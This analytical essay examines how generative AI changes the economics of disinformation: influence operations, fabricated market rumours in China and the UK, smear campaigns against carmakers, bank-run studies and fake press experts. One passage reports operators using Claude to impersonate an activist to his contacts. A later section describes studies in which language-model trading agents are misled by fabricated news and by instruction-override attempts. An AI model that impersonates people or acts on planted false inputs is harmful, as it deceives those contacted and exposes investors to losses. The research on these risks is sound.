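Most of these operations reached few real people. OpenAI found little or no engagement with the data-centre posts, and Anthropic found much the same for LKM's articles. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, reviewed well-documented campaigns for the analysis company Graphika and concluded that AI had made them faster and larger but not better. Many had poor grammar, garbled text in images or profile pictures still showing an AI tool's watermark. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop*, which analysed pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026, is less dismissive. It describes operators using AI for images and translation and adapting to avoid detection.

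### Is attention the real limit?

Making fakes more cheaply may not matter much if hardly anyone sees them. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume and that supply has very little effect. Free falsehoods were already plentiful online before generative AI, and most went unread. The average internet user sees very little misinformation, while a small group of highly partisan or distrustful people consumes most of it and already has as much as it wants. Most of the additional falsehoods will go unread too, because AI does not give people more time to read.

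They similarly argue that better fakes would make little difference. Forgers have had Photoshop for decades, and often do not bother to make their work look professional. People who get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets never see the fakes, however good they are. AI can also improve reliable news. Because reliable news is so much more common, they estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news to tip the balance.

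Third, they doubt that AI will persuade people by tailoring falsehoods to each of them. They argue that targeted political messages have small effects and that the main constraint is the cost of reaching people, which AI does not reduce. Simon and Altay later reached the same conclusion about elections in *Generative AI and elections*, calling the concerns "overblown in light of the available evidence". Meta's monitoring of the 2024 elections supports them. According to Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, the company judged the effect of AI on its platforms "modest and limited in scope".

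Simon, Altay and Mercier relied mostly on evidence from rich democracies with competitive media, and said the effects might be worse elsewhere. Part of their essay is also out of date. They set aside the possibility that chatbots could pose as real people and build relationships to mislead others, calling it "entirely speculative". Anthropic has since found operators linked to an Iranian opposition group who had Claude study about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts, imitate his style and talk to his contacts as if it were him. It is unknown whether this changed anyone's mind.

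The argument about attention still looks right for campaigns that need a mass audience, but it applies much less to a scheme aimed at one share, one journalist or one agency. The man who forged a takeover bid for Touchstone Exploration only needed the bid to look real enough to prompt an announcement, which other people would then spread for him.

The cost of a forgery can determine whether it is worth attempting. Suppose a forged dossier, meant for a single official, has a 1% chance of swaying a decision worth $1 million to the forger. Leaving aside the risk of prison, the expected gain is $10,000. The dossier is not worth producing if it costs $20,000, but it becomes worthwhile if AI cuts the cost to $5,000.

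The usual measure of impact could easily miss a forged dossier that sways an official. Anthropic and OpenAI both use the Breakout Scale, which rates an operation from one to six mainly by how far its content spreads. Evidence of an effect on policy can also raise the rating, but someone would first have to discover the forgery and its influence on the official. The companies also see only operations that used their own models and that they caught, often before those operations had time to find an audience.

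There is little direct evidence that narrow targeting works. In *The AI propaganda bots are here*, DiResta discusses a $2 million operation by the firm STOIC, whose fake accounts contacted members of the US Congress. DiResta thought it fairly ordinary, and argued that such operations can do little unless real people take up their messages. Anthropic describes an operation that used Claude to write testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. It linked the operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates, but its report is inconsistent about whether the two people gave the testimony.

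A small audience is also more likely to check, because an official with a budget to protect or a journalist with a reputation to lose has more reason to be careful than someone scrolling through X. AI's largest savings are on bulk text, which a single reader does not need. But bulk text can help to fool a reader who checks by searching online. The Russian-run institute with the "Svetofor coalition" had a website full of research, and OpenAI found that 34 of 36 sampled articles were copied from elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site. Anyone who looked the institute up would have found experts, publications and people recommending them, and would have had to contact one of the supposed authors to learn that something was wrong.

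## How does false news about a company or market make money?

People make money from false stories about companies in three main ways. They trade the company's shares before and after the story appears, collect advertising income from the people who open it, or take payment from a rival who wants the company to lose customers. A trader needs others to believe the story long enough to move the price, while someone who sells advertising needs many readers, whether or not they believe it. Text that costs little to produce is therefore worth far more to the advertising seller than to someone trading on a single rumour.

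### Why traders listen to rumours

Market manipulation means misleading other traders, through false information or sham trades, to move a price. A manipulator using a rumour usually buys shares, publishes false good news and then sells before the truth comes out to people who believe the news. A trader can also profit from false bad news by borrowing shares and selling them, publishing the news, then buying the shares back for less and returning them to the lender.

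Spreading a false rumour can be profitable even when everyone knows that many rumours are false, because some are true and a trader who ignored them all would miss those. Suppose a share is normally worth 100, but 120 if a takeover rumour is true. If half of such rumours are true and nobody can tell which, traders who hear one will pay 110. A fabricator who buys 1,000 shares at 100 and then starts a false rumour can sell them at 110, for a profit of 10,000. The buyers lose 10 a share when a rumour is false and gain 10 when it is true, so over many rumours they break even. Shareholders who sell after a true rumour bear the loss, because they get 110 for a share worth 120.

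Each additional fabricator makes rumours less credible, which lowers the profit for the others. Say there are ten true rumours a year, and people keep inventing more until the profit only just covers the cost of inventing one. Leaving aside punishment, the results are:

| Cost of a false rumour | False rumours a year | Share of rumours that are true | Price after a rumour | Total spent on false rumours |
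|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 50% | 110 | 100,000 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 20% | 104 | 160,000 |
| 1,000 | 190 | 5% | 101 | 190,000 |

Cheaper fakes raise total spending here because lower costs draw in new fabricators, whereas in the contest for a prize of 100 they left it unchanged. True rumours also lose most of their effect on the price. But cheap text lowers only part of a fabricator's costs, since he also has to tie up his own money in the shares.

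People believe anonymous fabricators like these because other people's rumours are sometimes true. A well-known commentator relies on his own reputation, which may survive several lies. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Bénabou and Laroque, 1992) models someone with real but imperfect private information who can lie about it. Because even an honest forecaster is sometimes wrong, a dishonest one can manipulate prices repeatedly without anyone ever being certain that he lied.

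For example, suppose an honest commentator is right 80 percent of the time. A dishonest one has equally good information but reports the opposite half the time, so he is right only 50 percent of the time. Readers initially think there is a 50 percent chance that a commentator is honest. After seeing him make one wrong prediction, they should lower that to 29 percent. If honest commentators never made mistakes, they should lower it to zero. Two correct predictions raise it from 29 percent to just over 50 percent, so a dishonest commentator can regain readers' trust by telling the truth for a while before lying again.

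Van Bommel's *Rumors* (2003) describes a trader who has true information but too little money to profit much from it. Suppose he knows that a company's shares, trading at 100, are worth 110. He buys the few he can afford and spreads word that good news is coming, without saying how good. His followers think the shares are equally likely to be worth 110 or 120, so they bid the price up to 115. He knows this is too high, so he sells at 115, bets on a fall, and profits again when the price settles at 110. If the shares had been worth 120, he would have kept them. The followers break even on average, so they have no reason to stop listening to him.

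### Seventeen articles about soda ash

Sun Zheyuan, a private investor from Chengdu, China, traded on false stories about a producer of soda ash, a raw material for glass. On the afternoon of 28 November 2023 he published four similar articles under the name "Dikan" on a platform run by the search company Baidu. In them he claimed that a boiler had failed at the producer's plant in Inner Mongolia, that production had stopped, and that repairs would take at least six months. Two days later he published 13 more in 42 minutes, claiming that an earthquake had damaged the factory. These claims were all false, according to Deep News' *Individual Born in 1997 Fined Nearly 500,000 Yuan for Using AI*.

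By the day after publication, the boiler articles had 2,061 reads and the earthquake articles 6,733. While spreading these stories, Sun traded soda ash futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price on a later date, and made 85,028.85 yuan after fees. A stoppage at a producer should push the price up, so the obvious plan was to buy before publishing. Press accounts do not give the direction or times of his trades, but the timing of the articles suggests this plan. Soda ash futures in China stop trading at 3 p.m. and start again at 9 p.m. Sun published both batches in that gap, and the last earthquake article came out about 11 minutes before trading resumed.

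Some investors asked the company about the stories on a question-and-answer site run by the Shenzhen stock exchange, and others reported Sun to an investor hotline. The company's lawyers wrote to him demanding that he stop. In January 2026 the Sichuan office of China's securities regulator notified him that it had opened a case, and on 3 August it announced that it would confiscate his profit and fine him 400,000 yuan.

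中国证券报's *用AI编造“小作文”，监管出手重罚* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the decision, says Sun argued, among other things, that his articles had no real effect on the market, that his profits did not come from them, and that he had long suffered from mental illness. The regulator replied that it treats profits from trading while such stories circulate as illegal gains, and that he had not shown he was unable to control his actions. The 85,000 yuan is therefore what he made while the stories were circulating, and how much of it he made because of them depends on whether they moved the price.

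Sun produced the articles by giving an AI tool rumours about the company that he had found online. 每日经济新闻's *3年前用AI编造“小作文”获利8.5万，“95后”投资者被罚没48.5万* (2026), a commentary on the case, argues that false stories used to take considerable time and effort to write. That is less true of market rumours, which can be very short. 王 (2026), in *重罚！用AI批量编造“小作文”获利八万五*, recalls an investor, Wang Yongfeng, who in 2023 took a real news report about the regulation of iron ore and changed the key words to soda ash. This gave him a false policy story about the market Sun wrote about, and he didn't need a language model to produce it.

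AI made it easy for Sun to publish many versions. This helped little with the boiler story, where one article got 1,749 of the 2,061 reads and the other three averaged about 100. It seems to have helped more with the earthquake story, where the most popular article got only a third of the reads. Publishing many versions may also mislead investors who never see them. A commentary in 每日经济新闻 points out that a chatbot that picks up a false story may repeat it when someone asks about the company, though it gives no example.

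### A takeover bid without a bidder

Woolcott's scheme depended on convincing one company. Between May and November 2024, he bought just under £70,000 of shares in Touchstone Exploration in his own name and those of his wife and son. He was in debt, and his barrister told the court he wanted to recover losses on the shares.

Tech Times UK reports that he approached Touchstone as "Simon Jones" of Griffon Partners, an invented private equity firm, and offered £154 million in cash. He wrote from an AOL email address and said malware had disabled his business account. To show that the buyer had the money, he forged an HSBC letter about an account holding £217 million and a £100 million credit facility. He also forged a letter from a fictitious solicitor at a real law firm. He used ChatGPT to help with the templates, but he downloaded the logos from Google, improvised the signatures and posted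 the documents from a stationery shop in Blackheath, where he lived.

Touchstone's chief executive, Paul Baay, thought the offer "too good to be true", because it was all in cash and almost double the share price. He still agreed to meet the buyer's representative at a London hotel. Woolcott came himself, now posing as "Greg Thomas" with a Boston accent, and said his client was skiing in Switzerland. He pressed for the board to announce the bid. He had also joined an online chat group for Touchstone investors, where he planned to leak it.

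The high bid price made Baay suspicious, but it also increased the scheme's potential profit. If the market had believed the bid, Woolcott's shares could have doubled in value, for a gain of around £70,000. A bid 30 percent above the share price would have looked much more normal but earned him at most about £21,000. Judged by expected gain alone, the smaller bid would have been better only if it was more than three times as likely to work.

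Woolcott owned less than a thousandth of Touchstone. The bid was about twice the company's market value, which puts that value at roughly £77 million. Other investors had far more at stake, and those who bought at the inflated price could together have lost many times what he stood to gain.

The FCA opened a criminal investigation in March 2025. *Lät ChatGPT fejka miljardbud* (Colliander, 2026) describes how investigators linked three phone numbers, which Woolcott had used for different characters, to one handset. A parking payment placed his car near the shop from which he had posted the documents, and Baay picked him out in an identification procedure. Investigators also used share-trading records, receipts and CCTV footage. On 10 November 2026 Southwark Crown Court sentenced Woolcott to two years in prison, suspended for two years, and ordered him to do 200 hours of unpaid work and pay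 costs of just over £4,600.

ChatGPT may have saved Woolcott some time and made the letters read better, but people were forging bank letters long before it existed. Colliander compares the case with a fake bid in 2023 for the office-space company WeWork. Jonathan Larmore, the property investor behind that bid, got five years in prison even though he made no money from it, and there is no indication that he used AI. Better documents would not have solved Woolcott's main problems, which were explaining the AOL address and the missing client, and inventing a buyer with a reason to pay double.

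### Stories that only need clicks

On 20 May 2026, a woman surnamed Wang, from Nanchong in Sichuan, posted an AI-written article of about 3,000 characters on the Chinese stock market to the news app Toutiao. Police said she wanted to earn money by attracting readers, according to 第一财经's *AI生成3000字股市谣言被处罚”上热搜，监管提醒AI不是“挡箭牌* (2026).

The article contained share price predictions and false news about regulation. 新华网's *网民滥用AI编造股市谣言被处罚* (2026) mentions invented claims about stamp duty, a tax on share trades, and about "T+0" trading, which would let investors sell shares on the day they buy them. Investors cannot normally do this with ordinary Chinese shares, so the change would interest almost anyone who trades. The local police imposed an administrative penalty on Wang, and Wang's article is no longer online.

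There is no sign that Wang traded on her story, and she did not need to in order to make money from it. Sceptical readers were less of a problem for her than for Sun or Woolcott, who needed traders to believe their rumours in order to move a price. Anyone could have written her article by hand, but 3,000 characters take hours to write and may earn almost nothing.

A case in Shanghai suggests how little such articles earn. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that two people, Liang and Guo, ran more than 4,000 accounts from five computers and three virtual servers. They used AI to rewrite stories on popular topics such as cars and finance, and published about 700,000 pieces. Many carried the false claim that sales were falling at several carmakers. The pieces drew 80 million views and earned just over 80,000 yuan, about 1 yuan per thousand views or 0.11 yuan per piece.

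No one could pay a writer out of 0.11 yuan, so this business would not exist without something like the rewriting tool, which produced more than 100 articles in five minutes. Older software that swaps words for synonyms could have done part of the job, though the results usually read badly. By contrast, Sun's trading profit was nearly 10,000 times the 9 yuan or so that his 8,794 reads would have earned at the Shanghai rate.

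People can also profit by rewriting rumours that others have started. In August 2025 a man surnamed Feng posted a false story on the messaging app WeChat about large new orders for a listed company's chips. The next evening another account operator, Ban, posted a more exaggerated version, which he later said an AI tool had written. Feng made 119.83 yuan from his story and Ban made 173.70 yuan. Sums this small look like income from readers rather than from trading. They also don't indicate how much such a story could harm investors who believed it.

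### Attacks on carmakers

A company can profit from a false story about a competitor without trading shares or selling advertising. Suppose a false report of brake failures loses a carmaker 100 sales, each worth 20,000 yuan in profit, or 2 million yuan in total. If all 100 buyers go to one close rival with the same profit per car, that rival gains 2 million yuan and could afford to pay well for the report. If the buyers spread evenly over ten such rivals, each gains only 200,000 yuan, and nine of them gain it without paying for the report. Paid attacks should therefore be most tempting where two products are close substitutes.

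China's electric car market has many such products, and people there buy and sell hostile coverage. ChinaEVHome's *CCTV Uncovers Disinformation and Paid Smear Campaigns in China’s NEV Industry* (2026) summarises an investigation by the state broadcaster. A car blogger with around 600,000 followers charged 38,000 yuan for a sponsored video over a minute long. Industry insiders said that "black deals" usually cost more, and that some influencers promote whichever side pays better. If such a blogger charged, say, 60,000 yuan for the false brake report, three extra sales would cover the fee.

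Someone without a following can use AI to publish a large volume of articles instead. In January 2026 the head of the car brand Deepal complained of large numbers of nearly identical AI-generated articles comparing its S07 with a competing model, the Arcfox T5, according to Internet Info Agency. A carmaker could profit from attacking a competing model. But the complaint came from an interested party, and the articles could also have come from someone like Liang and Guo, who wanted only clicks.

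Police went further in Yantai, Shandong province. Mothership's *12 people in China arrested for spreading fake news* (2025) says that Xiaomi, Huawei and Li Auto began reporting hostile articles about their electric cars in July 2025. Police arrested 12 people after a four-month investigation, it says. More than 8,000 accounts were shut down. iTiger's *Xiaomi, Huawei, and Li Auto Report Cases* describes posts whose writers posed as customers and made up bad experiences. Investigators traced more than 3,000 posts to newly registered and unusually active accounts, and suspected a network of paid commenters.

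AI's role in the Yantai case is less certain. OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Campaigns Harm Chinese Companies* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes criminal groups that used AI to mass-produce attacks on the same three companies. It probably refers to the same arrests, because it gives the same number of closed accounts, but its summary is AI-generated. These reports also don't name anyone who paid for the articles.

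Li Auto came closer to identifying a source in June 2026, when it reported a media company in Jiangxi province to the police for mass-producing false AI content about it. According to Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Reports AI-Generated False Content Incident; Company Apologizes Publicly* (2026), the media company apologised publicly. The apology is good evidence that the media company made the material, but it doesn't show whether a competitor ordered it or the media company wanted advertising income.

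The most direct accusation against a carmaker is Zeekr's against a rival brand, Avatr. In July 2026 Dianchetong reported that managers of Avatr's official group of more than 300 content creators had put together material about an incident in which Zeekr owners had trouble with cars locking across a border. Zeekr publicly accused Avatr and threatened legal action. If the accusation is right, Avatr hid its interest in the coverage, much as a front group does. The accusation does not involve AI, though, and apparently not much was fabricated, since the incident was real.

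Carmakers were making such accusations before AI text became common in these disputes. In April 2024 Li Auto's chief executive accused a Japanese carmaker of hiring marketing accounts to disparage its products and flood comment sections. An executive at Dongfeng Nissan replied that his company had always followed industry standards, according to Internet Info Agency.

Carmakers also have an interest in blaming bad publicity on paid attackers. Gizchina's *How China's "Black Traffic" Industry Targeted Xiaomi* describes a coordinated campaign that Xiaomi says began by December 2024, but notes that some criticism of its cars raises legitimate safety concerns. A company that persuades people to dismiss honest complaints as smears also gains an information rent. The arrests and the apology show that people mass-produce false stories about Chinese carmakers for money. None of these cases yet shows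 that a carmaker paid for AI-written falsehoods about a rival.

An attacker may earn more by charging a target to stop a false story than by charging its rivals to publish it. In the brake report example, each of ten rivals would pay at most 200,000 yuan to have the report published, while the carmaker would pay up to 2 million to stop it. China Daily reports that organised commentators also pressure car companies to give them advertising budgets. OECD's *AI-Driven Blackmail Ring Uses Fake Content to Extort Chinese Entertainment Industry* (2026) reports that a Chinese group used AI to fabricate attacks on celebrities and television shows, then charged artists and production companies for "protection". Police arrested 12 suspects. A blackmailer who can produce new attacks in minutes can also demand more money later.

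## Do false reports move prices?

False reports move prices, sometimes by a lot, but a fabricator who trades on one needs the move to last until he can close his position. The hoaxes that have moved the whole American stock market were over within minutes or, at most, an hour. Paid articles about small companies have pushed up share prices for months, which gave the people behind them time to sell.

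### Hoaxes that were over quickly

On 23 April 2013, hackers calling themselves the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The post cut the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by $136 billion within three minutes, according to *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026).

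Ten years later, on 22 May 2023, a picture of smoke rising beside the Pentagon spread on Twitter. It looked AI-generated. One of the accounts that shared it posed as a Bloomberg news feed and had a paid verification badge. The local fire department said there had been no explosion.

On 7 April 2025, share prices were falling because of President Trump's new tariffs. Social media accounts then reported that he was considering pausing them for 90 days. Television and news agencies repeated the claim, which seems to have started as a garbled account of an interview with his adviser Kevin Hassett. The White House called it fake news. Two days later, Trump announced a 90-day pause for most countries, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5 percent.

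| | Move in the S&P 500 | How long it lasted | Was AI involved? | Did anyone profit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP post, 2013 | Down about 1% | Minutes | No | No public evidence |
| Pentagon picture, 2023 | Down about 0.3% | Minutes | Apparently, in making the picture | No public evidence |
| Tariff headline, 2025 | From a clear loss on the day to a gain of over 3% | Less than an hour | No sign of it | No public evidence |

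The picture, the only one of the three that seems to have involved AI, had the smallest effect. The S&P 500 often moves by 0.3 percent for no clear reason, so the timing is the main evidence that the picture had any effect. The tariff headline had the largest effect, and it needed no forged evidence. Investors were hoping for that news and it was plausible; it came true within two days.

To profit from a hoax, an onlooker has to recognise that it is false and trade before everyone else does, which is hard to do in three minutes. The person who starts the hoax has an advantage because he can trade beforehand. In August 2000, a fake press release about Emulex, a maker of computer networking equipment, wiped out $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*). Mark Jakob, who wrote the release, had sold Emulex shares short and was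 losing money on them. After the price collapsed, he closed that position at a profit, then bought shares at the low price and sold them once it had recovered. He made about $240,000 before the authorities caught him.

### Articles that worked for months

The most detailed evidence on slower schemes comes from Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish articles about shares, often under pseudonyms. A public relations firm offered one contributor, Rick Pearson, money to promote companies without disclosing that he was paid. He went undercover, collected more than a hundred paid articles by other writers, and gave his evidence to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

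*Fake News* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2019) combines Pearson's articles with others from the SEC's investigation, for a total of 171 fake articles by 20 authors about 47 listed companies. It compares these with 334 apparently honest articles by the same authors. One fake article praised Biozone's drug-delivery technology. According to the SEC, the Biozone co-founder who paid for the article knew that the company had already given up trying to make an injectable drug with the technology.

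The researchers compared trading in the three days after each article with the company's usual volume, allowing for same-day press releases and official filings. After an ordinary article on Seeking Alpha or its competitor Motley Fool, trading was about 37 percent higher than usual. After a fake one, it rose by roughly another 50 percent. The difference was largest for small companies and those with many individual investors.

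Small companies' share prices also rose more in the months after a fake article than after an honest one. The 2019 draft puts the peak gain at 8 percent within six months in its introduction, but at 13 percent after about 60 trading days in its detailed results. In both accounts, the gain disappeared within a year and the shares ended lower than they started. Larger companies' share prices began to fall immediately, either because traders recognised the articles as fake or because these companies were already in trouble.

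A rise in a share price that lasts for months leaves plenty of time to sell. Galena Biopharma, a drug company, paid for at least twelve promotional articles, and its share price rose from about $2 in the summer of 2013 to over $7 the following January. In September the company raised $32.6 million by selling new shares. In January and February seven insiders sold more than $16 million worth of their own shares. The price fell steeply when news of these sales came out, and journalists exposed the promotion soon afterwards.

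These figures probably overstate the effect of the average paid article. Kogan and colleagues point out that the SEC tends to pursue cases where the price moved a lot. They also used software to look for signs of deception in about 350,000 other articles, and those it flagged as probably fake attracted no more trading than the rest. But small companies' shares did rise by about 5 percent after the flagged articles, then fell back.

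The findings in *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction*, another study of Seeking Alpha, differ more sharply. Fake articles drew more attention than honest ones, but trading rose less and the price reaction was weaker, so the market seemed to price them about correctly. The two studies used different sets of fakes and different comparison articles, which may explain part of the disagreement. In both, commenters could not tell which articles were fake. In the study by Kogan and colleagues, readers were less likely to write "wrong" or "not right" under a fake article than under an honest one.

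Readers could not pick out the fakes, so they became more wary of everything on these sites once they heard about the fraud. Kogan and colleagues compared the six months before the exposure in early 2014 with the six months after. Trading in response to articles fell, even for large companies, which had hardly any fakes written about them. It also fell for articles on Motley Fool, which was not part of the scandal. Reactions to newspaper articles, press releases and official filings did not change noticeably. The published version, *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (2023), puts this drop in trading at 23.5 percent for small companies.

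These articles all predate ChatGPT. Readers who could not spot a paid human writer's falsehoods are unlikely to do better with a model's, so that finding probably carries over to AI-written articles. The price effect may not, because articles by authors with more followers moved trading more, and a model cannot give an author followers. The detection software may also work less well on AI-written articles, because it looks for habits of human liars, such as avoiding the word "I". Even among these human-written articles, it missed 154 of the 171 known fakes.

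### Could a rumour empty a bank?

A false report about a bank could do more lasting damage than one about an ordinary company, because a bank may fail if enough customers withdraw their money, even if it was sound. Customers can now withdraw money by phone in seconds, and Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion within 24 hours in 2023. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, warned in November 2024 that generative AI could help people spread disinformation that causes bank runs and sudden market crashes, according to Cyprus Mail (2025).

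In February 2025 two British firms, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper, used AI to make false headlines and social media posts saying that bank customers' money was unsafe, and showed them to 500 people in the UK. About 34 percent said they were extremely likely to move their money, and another 27 percent said they were somewhat likely to. ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025) adds that about 80 percent said they were likely to share what they had seen.

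The firms used these answers to estimate how much money the adverts could move. Tech Monitor reports that they expected 1,000 adverts to make at least 405 people move their savings. With an average balance of £8,267, that would move £3.3 million, or £10.7 million if people also shared the adverts. Their main claim was that £10 of advertising could move up to £1 million.

About 121 average customers hold £1 million between them, so the headline claim implies that 8 pence of advertising can persuade a customer to empty their bank account. British banks often offer new customers £150 or more to switch. Fear may well be a stronger motive than a bonus, but a nearly 2,000-fold difference in cost is hard to believe.

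The estimate is so high because it treats people shown an advert online like people in a survey. Researchers put the material in front of survey participants, whereas most people scroll past adverts. Many who say they would move their money also never do, or check with the bank first. If one person in 100 takes in the advert, and one in ten of those expected to move their money does so, the £3.3 million shrinks to about £3,300. Deposit insurance also covers far more than £8,267, so the average customer has little to gain from rushing.

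Another reason the estimate could be too low is that it leaves out customers who withdraw because they see others doing so. *Bank Run, Interrupted*, a working paper, models this contagion and tests how messages from the bank affect it. But a language model simulates the depositors, so it too is weak evidence of what real customers would do.

OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) classes the British study as a hazard rather than an incident because no run took place. Lawfare goes further, saying the Financial Stability Board found that social media manipulation affected whether and how fast depositors withdrew money in recent runs. But Silicon Valley Bank had large real losses and most of its deposits were uninsured, so its customers had good reason to leave. Its collapse is therefore poor evidence that a false rumour could bring down a sound bank.

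Regulators have paid a good deal of attention to this risk. Kerbl (2025) reviewed five reports on AI and finance and found that their discussion of dangers from outside the financial sector was mostly limited to cyber attacks and misinformation. So far, though, the warnings are based more on what AI could do than on actual cases.

### Programs that trade on the news

Fabricators may increasingly need to fool programs as well as people. Some investors now let language models read the news and trade for them, and the trading platform Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts of this kind by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*

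For that paper, Wang and Saxena gave three recent models a position in a share and showed them real past hoaxes. All three sold everything after the fake Emulex press release. The models from DeepSeek and Google also sold in at least 90 percent of trials after the AP post and the Pentagon report. The OpenAI model almost always kept its shares, and its output usually included a statement that the news needed confirmation.

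Tests with old hoaxes can overstate a model's scepticism. When the AP post named Obama, as the original did, Google's model sold in only 28 percent of trials, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the post a hoax. When the post said "the President" instead, the model sold in 96 percent. The model seems to have recalled the hoax rather than evaluated the report, which would not help it with a new one.

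*Fake News, Real Crashes* reports a wider set of tests, mostly on a small, older model. Fabricated news changed that model's trading decision 62 percent of the time on average, compared with 14 percent for attempts to override its instructions. More powerful models resisted some kinds of false information but were still mostly misled by invented facts. *TradeTrap* (2025) found that fabricated news reduced one trading program's returns. Another program's returns held up only because its design limited what it could do. False stories still influenced its decisions.

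None of these studies gave people the tests they gave the models, so they do not show whether models are easier to fool than people. They also count some reasonable decisions as failures. It can make sense to act on an unconfirmed report, particularly if the price has not yet moved, as with the takeover rumour that was true half the time. Selling the whole position every time is harder to defend, and a person can also ask the company, as some investors did when they questioned the soda ash producer about Sun Zheyuan's articles.

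A clearer danger is that many programs will make the same mistake at the same time. If *N* traders make errors of variance σ², and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ².

Adding more traders averages out their independent errors but not the errors they share. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured this for seven language models, using the part of their trading that the gap between price and true value did not explain. The variance of that part was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models could not bring it below about 0.010. Models that were better at general reasoning traded more alike. An official relying on ten reports altered by the same fabricator has the same problem.

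Ross and colleagues then put models into a simulated market. With accurate information, the models kept the price closer to the share's true value than random traders did. But when every model read the same false commentary, which undervalued the share by 25 to 30 percent, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline. This is close to a worst case, since the models were the only traders and read the commentary in every round, with nobody correcting it.

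Wang and Saxena's own simulation includes other traders who buy when the price falls too low. Without language models in the market, a single fake headline barely moved the price. With 200 DeepSeek-based traders, it caused a fall of at least 5 percent in 92 percent of runs, and with 300 it did so in every run. The price recovered within minutes, as it did in 2013, but investors whose programs had sold near the bottom kept their losses. Someone who had sold short before posting the headline would have made money. Automatic trading halts and loss limits outside the model largely prevented these crashes.

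The 300 simulated investors, equal to only one in 500 of Robinhood's accounts, each held $30,000 of the same share. Their combined $9 million was a lot for that market, where selling $12 million over ten minutes normally lowered the price by 2.6 percent. Real investors spread their money over many shares, so a crash like this is much more likely in a small company that happens to be popular with these programs than in Apple or Microsoft. According to Wang and Saxena, the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that AI traders in general could trigger a market meltdown.

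### Why small companies make better targets

The same amount of buying moves a share's price more when few people trade it, and fewer people are there to check reports about the company. In the Seeking Alpha study, companies in the fake articles had an average of seven analysts following them, compared with 17 for companies in honest articles by the same authors. Individual investors held 77 percent of the shares in the first group and 50 percent in the second. Officials deny a false report about the White House within minutes, but nobody may correct one about an obscure drug company, whose managers may even have paid for it.

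Companies with less transparent accounts are more vulnerable too, according to Austin Moss's research, as described by University of Colorado Boulder (2025). Moss gives the example of Farmland Partners, an owner of American farmland, in *The Role of Accounting Information in an Era of Fake News*. In 2018 a pseudonymous Seeking Alpha author claimed that the company might have made up most of its earnings and could become insolvent. The company called the claims false, but its shares fell by about 40 percent in a day.

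Someone without much money can also make more from a false report about a small company than from one that moves the whole market. Christopher Woolcott put just under £70,000 into Touchstone Exploration. If he had bet the same amount against the S&P 500 before the AP hoax, a fall of 1 percent would have earned him at most £700, and he would have had only minutes to collect it. A rise of 8 percent in a small company's shares, the lower of the two estimates by Kogan and colleagues, would have earned him about £5,600, and he would have had months to sell. Borrowed money or options could multiply either profit but would not give him more time to take it.

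Thin trading limits how much a fabricator can make, because selling a large holding pushes the price down. Someone with £50 million to invest would do better in a large market, if he could produce a hoax good enough to move it. Small companies suit fabricators with small sums to invest. Cheap text matters most to them, because paying writers for a few months could easily use up a profit of £5,600.

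## How are experts and technical documents fabricated?

Someone who reads that a weedkiller is safe may never find out whether that is true, whereas someone who trades on a false rumour about a company usually soon learns it was false. The reader therefore has to rely on the author, the journal or the institution. Suppose she gives a stranger's claim about a chemical a 50 percent chance of being true, and a toxicologist's claim 90 percent. Attaching an invented toxicologist to the stranger's claim raises her confidence from 50 to 90 percent without giving her any new evidence.

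Zhang and Zhang wrote about counterfeit expert opinion with academic papers and technical reports in mind. The best-documented AI counterfeits so far are more ordinary, including some that give gardening advice.

### Experts who do not exist

In January 2026 Press Gazette, which covers the British news industry, named more than 50 experts who apparently do not exist. Waugh (2026) reports in *Named* that newspapers, magazines and websites had featured them more than 1,000 times. Barbara Santini, a supposed psychiatrist working for an online sex toy shop, appeared dozens of times. Three related companies, MyJobQuote, PriceYourJob and HomeHow, put forward more than 20 others, on subjects from gardening to interior design. These experts had no LinkedIn profiles or other social media, and readers had no way to hire them, which is odd for people promoting a business.

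The businesses behind such experts want links. Search engines treat a link from a newspaper as a sign that a site is worth showing, so a company whose "expert" gets into the paper can rise in the search results. Suppose a site for finding plumbers earns 5,000 a month in fourth place and would earn 8,000 in third. It can afford to spend up to 3,000 a month on fake experts to move up one place. Demand for plumbers stays the same, so the overtaken site loses about as much as the other gains, even though it may list better plumbers. This is a contest of the kind Tullock described.

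Some of the profit goes to middlemen. Waugh writes that several of the businesses appear to have hired agencies that use these tactics to improve search rankings. A business could therefore pay for press coverage without knowing that its expert does not exist.

Fake experts are more worrying when they give advice on health than on pruning roses, where a chatbot's answer will usually do and readers may come to little harm. One applicant to Pressflow, a service that connects journalists with experts, applied as a nutritionist with a photograph that showed her behind what looked like a three-foot banana. An AI detector rated the picture 99 percent likely to be AI-generated. Pressflow opened in late 2024 and noticed little use of AI until the second quarter of 2025. During one later surge, it rejected 25 of 37 applicants because it doubted they were genuine.

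NeoMam, a content agency that worked with Press Gazette, tried to measure how common such experts are. Its staff searched for each expert on their company's site, trade and review sites, and social media. They could not verify one in three of the experts in tabloid articles based on public relations material. The figure does not show how many were invented, because it includes people whom the staff found but who showed no sign of the expertise they claimed, and some of the others may be real people who keep off the internet.

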